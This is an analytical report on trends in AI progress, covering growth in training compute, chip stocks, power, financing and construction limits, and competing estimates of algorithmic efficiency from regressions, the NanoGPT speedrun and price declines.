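Lee points out that in many workplaces it isn't clear what needs doing, goals change along the way, and colleagues may disagree about whether the result is any good. METR tried to include some work of this kind in November 2026. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, describes two of the tasks that Kinniment and colleagues used. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

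Newer models are getting better at the first task, designing evaluations. METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 and some other recent models as "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". The bar must be lower than usefulness, since no design was judged useful. We also can't calculate a doubling time from these verbal grades, because nobody knows how far apart they are.

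More data of this kind will be slow to collect, because experts have to read and score each result, and they may disagree. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish, according to Newsroom America. Such tasks are also harder to train models on, because reinforcement learning works best when a program can check the answer. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor was therefore not surprised that models fell short on METR's open-ended tasks.

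Some OpenAI researchers described a similar weakness, telling the company that agents lack "research taste" and produce poor work that people must review closely before using it on a larger scale, Infobae reports. One researcher had no confidence that people would keep their advantage in ideas for long. The success rates from OpenAI's own tasks offer little evidence for or against this weakness, because researchers seldom delegate work that requires research taste. As of August, high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the tokens that OpenAI's agents produced.

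## Growth in compute and its limits

We can't tell from benchmark scores or workplace records whether the causes of progress will last. The best-documented cause is compute. Using data up to May 2024, Epoch AI attributed about two-thirds of the previous decade's improvement in language models to their growing scale. But companies rarely publish how much compute they use, and people often confuse different growth rates. The compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, while the world's stock of AI chips has grown about threefold. Training runs can't outgrow the supply of chips indefinitely, which is one of the better reasons to expect a slowdown.

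### How researchers estimate compute

For a single training run, the basic calculation is

training compute = number of chips × peak speed of a chip × utilisation × training time

where utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips reach in practice. Meta trained its model Llama 3.1 405B for 72 days on 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second at 16-bit precision, so at full speed the run would have come to about 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI puts it at 4 × 10^25, which implies a utilisation of 40%.

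When a developer keeps such details secret, Epoch AI estimates training compute from the size of the model and its training data or, if those are unknown, from its benchmark scores. It labels these estimates low-precision. One of them, 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP for Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, is based on benchmark scores, so it isn't evidence that more compute produces better scores.

Researchers usually estimate the computing capacity of a company's whole fleet of chips from electrical power or spending. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, Friar (2026), OpenAI's chief financial officer, put the data centres that OpenAI uses at 0.2 gigawatts (GW) at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts these figures into H100-equivalents, units of capacity equal to one H100, by assuming that OpenAI's new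 chips match the mix Nvidia was selling a few months earlier. The mix matters a lot because newer chips provide more capacity per watt. An H100 with its share of the surrounding equipment draws about 1,450 watts. Nvidia's newer GB200 draws about 2,090 watts but has 2.5 times the capacity, so a gigawatt of GB200s provides 1.2 million H100-equivalents, compared with 690,000 for a gigawatt of H100s.

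Estimated from power capacity, OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 is 1.74 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval from 1.25 to 2.19 million. Part of the uncertainty comes from a 10% chance that OpenAI's gigawatt figures include cooling and other overheads. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud spending of $16.3 billion gives 1.64 million. The two methods agree less well for the end of 2024, giving 384,000 from power and 506,000 from spending.

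Figures for other companies are less reliable. Anthropic's 1.4 GW comes from a memo that OpenAI sent to its investors, and Anthropic's reported cloud bill for 2025 was 42% of OpenAI's, not the 74% one would expect from the power figures. The interval for Google DeepMind is wide, from 1.0 to 2.5 million H100-equivalents, because outsiders don't know how Google divides its chips between the lab and its other businesses.

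Epoch AI estimates the world's stock of AI compute from chip sales. It estimates that Nvidia sold 791,000 H100s and H200s in the third quarter of 2024, with an interval from 676,000 to 930,000. Its figures for Amazon's own chips are more speculative. Chips also take time to install after they are sold. Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). About 16 million of them were running if installation takes one quarter, and about 12 million if it takes two.

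Satellite images and building permits provide a check on individual data centres. Epoch AI infers each data centre's power from its cooling equipment. These estimates could be off by as much as a factor of two, though they were off by at most a factor of 1.5 where another estimate existed.

Errors of this size matter when comparing companies, but much less when estimating growth. OpenAI's fleet has been growing about fourfold a year, and at that rate it would grow from the bottom of the interval for the end of 2025 to the top in five months.

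### Four series with different growth rates

The table gives Epoch AI's estimates for the series that people most often confuse.

| Series | Recent level | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Largest training run | 5 × 10^26 FLOP (xAI's Grok 4, 2025) | 5× since 2020 |
| All AI chips sold so far | 20 million H100-equivalents (end of 2025) | 3.3× since 2022 |
| AI chips sold in one quarter | 4 million H100-equivalents (end of 2025) | 2.5× since 2024 |
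| OpenAI's fleet | 1.7 million H100-equivalents (end of 2025) | 4× in 2024 and 2025 |

Training compute has the longest record. Epoch AI found that the compute used to train models that were among the ten largest of their day grew 5.3-fold a year from 2010 to May 2024, slowing to about 4.2-fold after 2018. Training compute for language models grew faster until about 2020, when it caught up with that of the largest models in other fields, and then grew about fivefold a year. Extrapolating from GPT-3, which took 3 × 10^23 FLOP in 2020, would have worked well. Fourfold annual growth predicts a largest run of 10^25 FLOP by March 2023, and fivefold growth predicts 3 × 10^25. GPT-4, released that month, took about 2 × 10^25.

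This series has few recent data points, because the leading companies have published little since early 2025. Grok 4, the largest training run for which Epoch AI has an estimate, used 25 times as much compute as GPT-4, which was released 28 months earlier. That is growth of about fourfold a year, at the bottom of the 90% interval for the trend. Companies also choose how much of their compute to put into one model. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes how the biggest pretraining runs lost favour in 2025 after OpenAI's GPT-4.5 disappointed. Such a pause is weak evidence of how large a run was possible.

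If additions to the stock of chips keep growing about 2.5-fold a year, growth in the stock should settle at about the same rate, because the stock can't outgrow the additions for long. It has nearly settled already: Epoch AI found that total capacity grew only 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, though capacity for running agents grew faster. The 3.3-fold average is higher because it includes 2023, when additions grew about sixfold. A forecast that starts today should therefore use about 2.5-fold a year.

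Epoch AI sees some signs that additions are slowing further, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin. Meanwhile, shipments of TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs and Broadcom supplies, doubled in capacity from the previous quarter to 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026.

The measured growth of a company's fleet also depends on the unit. OpenAI's power tripled in each of 2024 and 2025, but its computing capacity quadrupled because newer chips do more per watt. In dollars, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute spending is growing threefold a year and Anthropic's fourfold. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Part of that increase went to higher prices, since hourly chip rental prices rose by about 30% in the first months of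 2026.

### If OpenAI's power kept tripling

Three year-end figures are weak evidence of a trend, but extending them shows how soon exponential growth in physical equipment would run into limits such as electricity supply. According to Epoch AI, the United States generated an average of 477 GW of electricity in 2023, from about 1,200 GW of installed capacity.

| End of year | Power if it triples yearly | Share of average US output in 2023 | Plans and outside forecasts |
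|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 5.7 GW | 1% | 5–6 GW |
| 2027 | 17 GW | 4% | about 12 GW |
| 2028 | 51 GW | 11% | |
| 2029 | 154 GW | 32% | |
| 2030 | 462 GW | 97% | 30 GW |

The tripling can plausibly last through 2026. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Meets Key AI Computing Capacity Goal Ahead of Schedule* (2026) reports that by April OpenAI had signed contracts for 10 GW in the United States, a goal it had set for 2029. After 2026, OpenAI's plans imply slower growth. Its internal forecast for 2027 is a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts, which would be about 2.5-fold annual growth if it means 12. It plans 30 GW for 2030, according to an investor memo described in Key Context's *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*. A fleet that tripled every year would pass 30 GW in mid-2028.

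Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had committed about $1.4 trillion to its 30 GW, or $47 billion per gigawatt. At that price, going from 51 to 154 GW during 2029 would cost $4.8 trillion, several times what the whole industry spends in a year. Extending the trend to 2029 is therefore unjustified, and it is more useful to estimate how gradually growth will slow.

### Taking a larger share of the world's chips

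For a while, leading companies can increase their compute faster than the world's stock of AI chips grows by taking chips from other users. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's running AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20%, and the five best-equipped developers probably used less than half. Much of the rest ran smaller developers' models, image and video generators, and the systems that choose posts and advertisements for social media.

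If a company's share is s0 today, its fleet grows by a factor a each year and the world stock by a factor w, its share reaches s after

t = ln(s/s0)/ln(a/w) years.

In Epoch AI's illustration, the two leaders start with a combined 20% of the world's compute, and their compute grows fourfold a year while the world's grows threefold. Their share reaches 40% after about two and a half years and 80% after five. If the world's compute grows 2.5-fold a year, the more recent figure, their share reaches 80% after three years, which is the end of 2028 if counted from the end of 2025.

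Even this may be generous. Long-term contracts tie up much of the remaining capacity, and Google and Meta earn a great deal from the chips behind their advertising. If the two leaders can't get more than half of the stock, their extra growth ends around the end of 2027. But owners do give up chips for a high enough price. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's existing Colossus 1 data centre, about 300,000 H100-equivalents.

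Once the leading AI companies' share of chips stops rising, their computing capacity can grow only as fast as the total chip supply. This limit permanently lowers their growth rate, even if they have enough electricity and money.

### Power and chip manufacture

In 2024 Epoch AI examined how large a training run could be by 2030. It considered power, chips, data and latency, which is the minimum time each training step takes because its calculations have to happen in order.

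| Constraint | Largest feasible run by 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Power at one site | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power across many US sites | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chip manufacture | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Training data | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Latency | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible, and that power would be the first constraint. Such a run would use 5,000 times as much compute as training Llama 3.1 405B, which needed 27 MW. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient, a switch to 8-bit arithmetic to double efficiency again, and runs to last three times as long. Together these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 6 GW.

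If training compute grew fivefold a year from Grok 4, the largest run would reach 2 × 10^29 FLOP in the spring of 2029 and exceed 3 × 10^30 by the end of 2030, which is above the highest estimate of what power supply would allow. The analysis therefore supports the current trend continuing for a few more years, but not for the rest of the decade.

Some of its assumptions now look cautious. It expected US data centres to have about 30 GW for AI in 2030, shared among all companies, but OpenAI alone now plans that much worldwide. It also assumed that about 100 million H100-equivalents could go to training. That is five times the total sold by the end of 2025, but at 2.5-fold annual growth the world stock passes 100 million in late 2027. However, the planned power capacity may not be built, and the chip figure depends on expanding the supply of high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, which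 joins memory and processor in one unit.

Power limits growth less than the comparison with national output suggests. Developers can add gas turbines or solar farms within three to five years of deciding to, and Epoch AI expected the power infrastructure for a 2030 run to cost only about 40% as much as the chips. The difficulty is that developers must order power years in advance. A company that triples its power use every year and waits three years for a new plant must order enough to supply 27 times its current use.

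### Construction lead times

A fixed wait for compute delays exponential growth without slowing it, if companies order far enough ahead. A wait that lengthens with the size of the project does slow growth, and Epoch AI argued in September 2025 that waits for compute lengthen in this way. Renting a few thousand chips takes almost no time, and buying tens of thousands takes about half a year. A new data centre takes one to two years, a very large one up to three, and a new cutting-edge chip factory four to five. Overall, each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the wait.

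The argument also depends on investors' caution. Most investors wouldn't increase compute spending a thousandfold at once, so they invest in stages and wait to see what each stage earns. Longer construction delays the next decision. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's compute stock was growing about 2.2-fold a year, and at that pace a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2030. With lengthening lead times, it would arrive around 2035, and average growth would fall to about 1.5-fold a year.

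Over a year later, OpenAI seems to invest in stages. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reveals its data center capacity tripled to 1.9GW in 2025* (2026) reports Friar's statement that the company commits capital "in tranches" against demand. But the slowdown has not shown up in spending. OpenAI committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Renting existing chips requires no construction, and revenue has grown so fast that investors haven't had to wait long for a signal. The argument could still hold for later years, when there will be fewer chips left to rent.

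*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that the computing capacity of leading AI supercomputers doubled every nine months, and Epoch AI finds that the record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The largest site in November 2026 was SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, with 1.5 million H100-equivalents. The largest in Epoch AI's list of planned sites is Meta's Hyperion, which should reach 3.7 million by January 2028. That increase over 14 months would mean doubling every 11 months, which is slower than both earlier rates.

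Companies might still add capacity that such lists miss, but it would be difficult. Gigawatt sites take about 2.1 years to build, according to Epoch AI, so one that opens in January 2028 would normally have been under construction, and visible to satellites, since late 2025. But xAI built its first Colossus in 122 days, and owners can expand existing sites faster than they can start new ones.

### Money

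The five largest cloud and internet companies that build AI data centres (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) have increased capital spending by about 70% a year, while chip performance per dollar improves by 49% a year. Together, these rates give 2.5-fold annual growth, the same as the measured growth in compute added each quarter, so spending and chip prices account for that growth well.

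Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put the large builders' capital spending for 2026 at nearly $700 billion and reported that this would still not buy enough compute to meet demand. Stewart gives a projection of over $1 trillion for 2027. If spending barely passes $1 trillion, its growth would drop to around 45%, and the capacity of newly sold chips would grow about 2.1-fold instead of 2.5-fold.

These companies used to pay for data centres out of profits. In June, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that their capital spending would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026, so further growth requires borrowing or other outside money. Lenders have been willing so far. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt for a building programme that Anthropic announced when its revenue was below $9 billion a year. About $35 billion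 of it pays for Google's TPUs, which a separate company buys and leases to Anthropic for five years. If Anthropic stops paying, investors can recover money from the chips, and Broadcom covers most of any remaining loss.

Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit, which seems right for the next year or two. But this debt mostly reflects lenders' confidence in Broadcom and in Google, which guarantees part of the rent on the data centres. Broadcom backs all but $4.5 billion of the chip debt, and that unbacked part pays 8.5% interest, against 5.75% for the largest guaranteed part. Guaranteeing ten times as much debt would be much riskier for the guarantors.

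Revenue is the better argument for continued growth, because companies that can pay for chips from sales don't depend on investors to keep funding them. You and Bye (2026) estimate in *An update on AI's most important number* that OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning at a rate of $105 billion a year in August 2026, up from $30 billion at the start of the year. Anthropic's reported revenue of $65 billion a year exceeded its compute spending of about $40 billion a year.

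The size of the economy sets a harder limit. AI capital spending of $1 trillion is almost 1% of world output. If the leading companies had already absorbed most of the world's chips and still wanted their compute to grow fourfold a year, spending would have to rise about 2.7-fold a year, even with chips improving at their current rate. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, it would pass $7 trillion in 2029. Epoch AI judges such growth feasible only if AI greatly accelerates economic growth.

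### From fivefold growth to 1.5-fold

A last contribution to training compute, longer runs, will probably end first. The duration of frontier runs has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, Epoch AI found. It can't grow much further because a company that starts later can use better chips and algorithms. Suppose these improve at a continuous rate g and a run of length L must finish on a fixed date. Its useful output is then proportional to

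L × e^(−gL),

which is greatest when L = 1/g. With algorithms improving threefold a year and chips 1.35-fold, g is ln(3 × 1.35), or 1.4 a year, so the best length is 8.6 months. Epoch AI expects frontier runs to reach that length around May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

Removing each source of growth in turn gives a rough path for the largest training run:

| What has stopped growing | Growth of the largest run per year |
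|---|---|
| Nothing | 5× |
| Length of runs (around 2027) | 3.6× |
| Also the leaders' share of the world's chips (around the end of 2028) | 2.5× |
| Also spending on chips | 1.5× |

If the first two changes happen on those dates and spending keeps growing, the largest run at the end of 2030 will use about 5 × 10^29 FLOP. That is a seventh of what steady fivefold annual growth from Grok 4 would give, though steady growth would reach that size only 14 months earlier. It is also within a factor of three of what Epoch AI thought feasible in 2024. Developers could postpone the slowdown by giving the largest run a larger share of their chips, since most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments. Epoch AI thought this could sustain fivefold annual growth for a year or two.

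In the last row, spending is flat and compute doubles every 20 months instead of every five. *Slowdown After 2028* predicts a similar slowdown, with training compute growing three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029, so that about six years' worth of progress takes 20 to 25 years. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) argues that halving the growth rate of compute would also halve the growth rate of time horizons. But revenue more than tripled in eight months, so flat spending by 2029 looks pessimistic unless AI companies stop finding new customers.

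### Deliberate limits

People can also decide to slow the growth of compute. In November 2026 US voters opposed data centres in local ballots. A developer that is refused a site loses the time it has already spent there, up to about two years, while its other sites go ahead. OpenAI lost or suspended projects in Texas, Britain and Norway and still reached its 10 GW goal, signing three of those gigawatts in 90 days, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal years ahead*. Local opposition has so far caused delays, but it would reduce the growth rate if it spread to most of the places with spare grid connections, because those are already scarce.

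OpenAI's training pauses in 2026 were a smaller interruption. A one-month pause delays the next model by about a month, but construction and chip deliveries continue, so the next training run can still be as large as expected from the trend.

An agreement to pace development could change the rate of growth. Under OpenAI's proposal for limits based partly on perplexity, progress would depend on how quickly developers' methods of monitoring AI improved. The proposal would limit models' capabilities without limiting the number of chips companies own. If Kaplan is right that a perplexity limit would push developers towards reinforcement learning, they could comply with it and keep expanding their compute as before.

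## Estimates of algorithmic efficiency

If growth in compute slows, developers can still improve models with better algorithms and data. Published estimates of how much compute these save range from less than twofold to 60-fold a year. Most of that spread comes from differences in what researchers measure. Some measure how well models predict text and others use benchmark scores, and some study frontier models while others study models that later match them with less compute.

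### Regressions on scale and date

The oldest of these designs takes many published models and separates the improvement due to size from the improvement due to date. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, started from a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's loss (its log-perplexity) from its size and training data:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of adjustable numbers in the model, D is the number of tokens in the training data, and E is the loss that no model can get below. A, B, α and β are constants. Ho and colleagues then let each unit of size and data count for more in later years:

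N_eff = N × e^(a(Y − Y0)) and D_eff = D × e^(b(Y − Y0))

Y is the year of the model and Y0 is a reference year. Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so the compute needed to reach a given loss falls by a factor of e^(a+b) each year and halves every ln 2/(a + b) years.

Using data from 231 language models, Epoch AI estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every 8 months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. That is a 2.8-fold efficiency gain per year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. Epoch AI also estimated that the Transformer, the network design that nearly all current language models use, contributed the equivalent of almost two years of this progress. But it attributed 60–95% of the overall improvement in performance to larger models and more data.

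Scale and date are hard to separate because compute grew steadily throughout the period. Suppose performance is

k × (ln C + rt),

where C is compute, t is the year, r is the rate of efficiency gain and k is the benefit of extra compute. If all developers increased their compute at the same rate g, performance would rise by k(g + r) a year, and the data would determine that product without determining r. With compute growing fourfold a year, a true k 20% higher than the fitted one would reduce a 2.8-fold efficiency gain to 1.9-fold. A k that was 20% lower would raise it to 5.2-fold. Those two small errors cover nearly the whole published interval. Models that are unusually large or small for their date help to separate the effects, but most models follow the trend.

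The regression also assumes that all developers have equally good algorithms at any given time. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho concedes that this is false and cites a critique by Parker Whitfill. If the richest developers also have the best methods, the regression can't separate the effect of spending from the effect of better methods. Whitfill argued that the true rate could be substantially faster or slower, perhaps as much as nine times slower. With newer data, the interval around the original estimate widened to between 1.5-fold and 64-fold a year.

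Regressions on benchmark scores give higher figures. The ECI project estimated a sixfold improvement a year with its main method and a 20-fold improvement with another. These figures include some gains from post-training, the stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and reason, while the 2024 regression covered only pretraining.

### The cheapest model at each score

The 60-fold figure comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from AI. The figure is an estimate of catch-up progress, the fall in the training compute needed to match an earlier model's capability.

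The analysis uses the scores of models from 2023 to 2025 on the Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which averaged ten benchmarks. For each score level (5 points, 10 points and so on), it finds the models that set a new record for the least training compute used to reach that level, then fits a straight line to the logarithms of those records. The weighted average of the slopes corresponds to a 57-fold efficiency gain a year, which MIRI rounds to 60, and the median slope to a 16-fold gain. After considering other evidence, MIRI expected a gain of about 20-fold for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

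The average is much higher than the median because of a few extreme slopes. The compute needed to score 45 points fell at a rate of 30,000-fold a year, based on only seven months of data. Without that level, the weighted average would be 25-fold. The first model to reach 45 points was xAI's Grok 3, which used an enormous amount of compute. About a week later, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored as well with perhaps a tenth as much. That gap reflects a difference in efficiency between the two companies, but the method counts such differences as progress over time. Epoch AI gives a more extreme example, in which GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. Extended over a year, that is a 5^12-fold improvement, or about 244 million-fold.

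The median is much less sensitive to such cases, but newer models may score well partly because their developers trained for the benchmarks or because the questions leaked into the training data. The method also picks the lowest compute estimate at each level, so it favours models whose compute has been underestimated.

Reasoning training further complicates these estimates because it shifts some computation from training to use. The MIRI analysis compares two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B, in its reasoning mode, outperformed Qwen2.5-72B, released seven and a half months earlier, with about a tenth of the training compute. But it cost more to run, because it used many more tokens per answer at a similar price per token. Measured by total cost, progress between these two models was much smaller than the training figures suggest.

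Catch-up progress is a good measure of how quickly a capability spreads but a poor measure of how quickly the frontier moves, since the leading developer has no better model to copy. The best open models that fit on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*.

### Experiments and the effect of scale

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by training models with and without a particular innovation. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, did this for the main innovations of 2012 to 2023. They wanted to explain the 2024 regression, which implied that models became about 22,000 times as efficient over that period.

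At small scale, they could account for only a fraction of this. They took a small modern Transformer, changed one component at a time and measured how much compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most innovations gave less than a twofold gain. All of them together, including the replacement of the LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time, gave a 7.9-fold gain. This is less than the 21.7-fold gain predicted by multiplying the separate gains, because some of the improvements overlap. Adding published estimates for innovations they did not test, such as better data, raised the total to about 76-fold, leaving a factor of almost 300 unexplained.

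Most of the missing gain seems to depend on scale. When Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers of several sizes, the Transformer's advantage was 7.9-fold at a fairly high loss and 29-fold at a lower one, which takes more compute to reach. Extrapolating these results to 2023 compute budgets, about 10^22 FLOP, gives early Transformers a 352-fold advantage.

Correcting how developers divided compute between model size and training data also mattered more at large scale. From 2020, an influential scaling law by Kaplan and colleagues led developers to make models too large for their training data. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion, a rule known as Chinchilla scaling after the model they trained. By 2023 this correction accounted for an efficiency gain of about 3.7-fold. The remaining innovations, which help equally at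 every scale, contributed a 2.6-fold gain. The three factors multiply to about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year.

This changes the meaning of the rate. If the loss of both networks follows a power law in compute, but the Transformer's falls more steeply, then the Transformer's advantage is itself a power law:

G(C) = G0 × C^s

If compute grows by a factor g each year, the advantage grows by g^s each year even if nobody invents anything. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that Transformers of one fixed design, trained on ever more compute at the historical rate of 4.1-fold a year, would appear to gain 63% a year in efficiency over LSTMs. That implies an s of about 0.35. The same models would show no growth in efficiency when measured against an ordinary Transformer.

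With an s of 0.35, the apparent gain would fall from 63% a year to about 37% if compute grew 2.5-fold a year, and to 15% if it grew 1.5-fold. Slower growth in compute would therefore look like slower algorithmic progress. It could also slow actual invention, because researchers may overlook a method that only helps at a scale too large for them to test.

The evidence for such large effects of scale is weak. Epoch AI objects that the LSTM experiments used less than 10^17 FLOP, so the conclusions about frontier models rest on an extrapolation across about five orders of magnitude. A small error in either slope would greatly change the 352-fold figure, although the two scale-dependent innovations still accounted for most of the gain when the difference between the slopes was changed by a quarter. Better-tuned LSTMs might also narrow the gap. Scale also does little to explain recent progress,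 since Ho notes that capabilities improved in 2025 without much growth in training compute.

The experiments also don't cover anything after 2023. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that reasoning models achieved what would otherwise have taken ten times the pretraining compute, at a much higher cost per answer. There isn't enough public data on post-training to say how fast such gains accumulate.

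### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, gives an unusually complete record of improvements at small scale. Entrants use eight H100 chips to train a language model with 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, to a fixed loss on a fixed collection of web text. The fastest time wins. The contest began in May 2024 with a time of 45 minutes. By April 2026, 82 successive records had brought this below two minutes, a 33-fold speed-up (METR, 2026).

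Thirty-three-fold in 23 months is about sixfold a year, but that rate is misleading because the starting program lacked many techniques that researchers already knew. METR (2026) classified the first 77 records, which together gave a 31-fold speed-up, by where the ideas came from:

| Origin of the idea | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Taken directly from papers or software libraries | 6.7× |
| Adapted from existing work | 3.0× |
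| Invented in the contest | 1.6× |

The first 20 records contained only one real invention, an optimiser called Muon. An optimiser is the part of the program that calculates how to adjust the model after each batch of text. Developers later used Muon to train large models such as Kimi K2. Many other gains were simple. For example, the 12th record, a 30% speed-up, came from switching to a newly released software library. By January 2025, most of the improvements that could easily be borrowed from elsewhere had been adopted. From then to April 2026, training time fell by 57%, roughly halving each year.

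*Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach, 2026) treats the contest as a record of progress since GPT-2 in 2019, because the starting program matched GPT-2's performance. Spread over seven years, the same gain of about 30-fold comes to 1.6-fold a year. Nearly all of it came from doing fewer operations. Running the chips more efficiently contributed only about 1.1-fold, although the starting program was already well tuned to use them efficiently.

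The contest fixes the training text, so it excludes gains from better data. Gundlach estimates that better data and better use of it would add another tenfold gain since 2019, raising the rate of improvement to about 2.2-fold a year. Much of that tenfold gain comes from avoiding mistakes in GPT-2's training, such as repeating the same text many times. Better text alone may account for a two- to fourfold gain.

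Improvements found on small models do not always work on large ones. Contestants tune their programs to one model size and one target loss, and the contest's founder has said that some of the improvements probably won't scale. Gundlach found that the speed-ups were only slightly smaller on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. This is some evidence that the improvements scale, but frontier models are hundreds of times larger.

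METR estimates that each 1% improvement in speed took about 16 hours of labour, based on interviews with two leading contestants and an AI model's estimates of the work behind each record. This figure did not rise noticeably as the record fell from three minutes to a minute and a half, though METR doubts that this would hold over a wider range. Four of the records up to March 2026 are credited jointly to a person and an AI agent.

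### Falling prices

Prices are easier to observe than training compute, but they reflect more than efficiency. *The Price of Progress* multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest price per token at the time, then fitted

ln(price) = b0 + b1 × ln(p/(1 − p)) + b2 × t

where p is the model's score and t is time. The coefficient b2 gives the change in price at a constant score. For models that offered the best score for their price, it corresponds to a fall of 5- to 10-fold a year between April 2024 and late 2025.

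Counting tokens matters because a reasoning model can have a low price per token and still be expensive if it writes long answers. The rate at which prices fall also depends on the score a model has to reach. On a test of graduate-level science, the price fell 31-fold a year for the highest band of scores but only 1.7-fold a year for the lowest. On software tasks, *The Price of Progress* had too few data points to establish that the price had changed at all.

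To isolate efficiency, the analysis first looked only at open-weight models, which any company can download and sell access to. Competition should keep their prices close to the cost of running them. It then divided the trend by the fall in the price of computing. That left about threefold a year. With Epoch AI's current figure of about 1.5-fold a year for chip performance per dollar, the two ends of the range break down as

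5 ≈ 1.5 × 1.1 × 3 and 10 ≈ 1.5 × 2.2 × 3.

The first factor is cheaper chips and the last is efficiency. The middle factor is what remains after subtracting the other two on a logarithmic scale, and is attributed to competition and other commercial effects. *How fast is algorithmic progress in AI inference*, by Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, estimates an efficiency gain of 3- to 10-fold a year after removing the effects of cheaper chips and commercial factors.

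Roodman's more recent estimate for Epoch AI, a 13-fold fall per year, also combines the effects of chips, efficiency and competition. Dividing it by 1.5 to remove the effect of chips leaves an almost ninefold fall per year from efficiency and competition together.

The fitting method can change a price trend as much as any of these adjustments. When records are short and noisy, even methods chosen in good faith can give estimates that differ a hundredfold. *Inference costs for hard coding tasks* fitted the same coding benchmark in three ways. Minimising errors in cost gave a halving time of 2.4 months, or a 31-fold fall in cost per year. Minimising errors in the date gave a halving time of one month, or a fall of over 3,000-fold per year. A compromise between the two gave about 360-fold per year.

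### Data, distillation and double counting

By early 2026, three well-known estimates of the rate of algorithmic progress were similar. The 2024 regression gave 2.8-fold a year, *The Price of Progress* gave threefold, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had guessed about fourfold. Byrnes (2026) argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that the agreement is a coincidence, because the three numbers describe different things.

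Byrnes thinks the regression mostly reflects the growing advantage of Transformers as compute increased. In his view, improvements to the core learning algorithm, other than the Transformer itself and the Chinchilla correction, have added up to a less than tenfold gain since 2018, or about 30% a year.

Byrnes attributes the price trend mainly to distillation, in which developers train a small model on the output of a larger one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of a larger model's performance with 3% of the training compute, not counting the compute used to train the larger model.

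One objection is that distillation should lower costs only once, when developers first adopt it. Byrnes replies that the teacher models keep improving, so a developer can distil a better teacher into a smaller student that still matches last year's student. If so, the price of a given capability keeps falling only while someone keeps paying to train better frontier models, and it would fall more slowly if frontier progress slowed.

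Amodei's figure of a fourfold gain each year would compound to about 16,000-fold over seven years, which Byrnes finds implausible for Transformers, though Amodei may have meant only the current rate. Byrnes also suspects double counting. Suppose a company buys more chips, and the difficulty of connecting them cuts utilisation from 60% to 40%. If its engineers then restore utilisation to 60%, that is a 1.5-fold improvement inside the company, but an outsider who has already counted the new chips at 60% utilisation should not count it again.

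Byrnes, who has no experience of training language models, checks the argument against nanochat, a program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. It trains a model as good as the largest GPT-2 for $73, compared with about $43,000 in 2019. Byrnes suggests that the 600-fold fall could break down like this:

| Source | Factor over seven years | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6× | 1.3× |
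| Better data | 8× | 1.35× |
| Better learning algorithms | 5× | 1.26× |
| Better use of the hardware | 2.5× | 1.14× |

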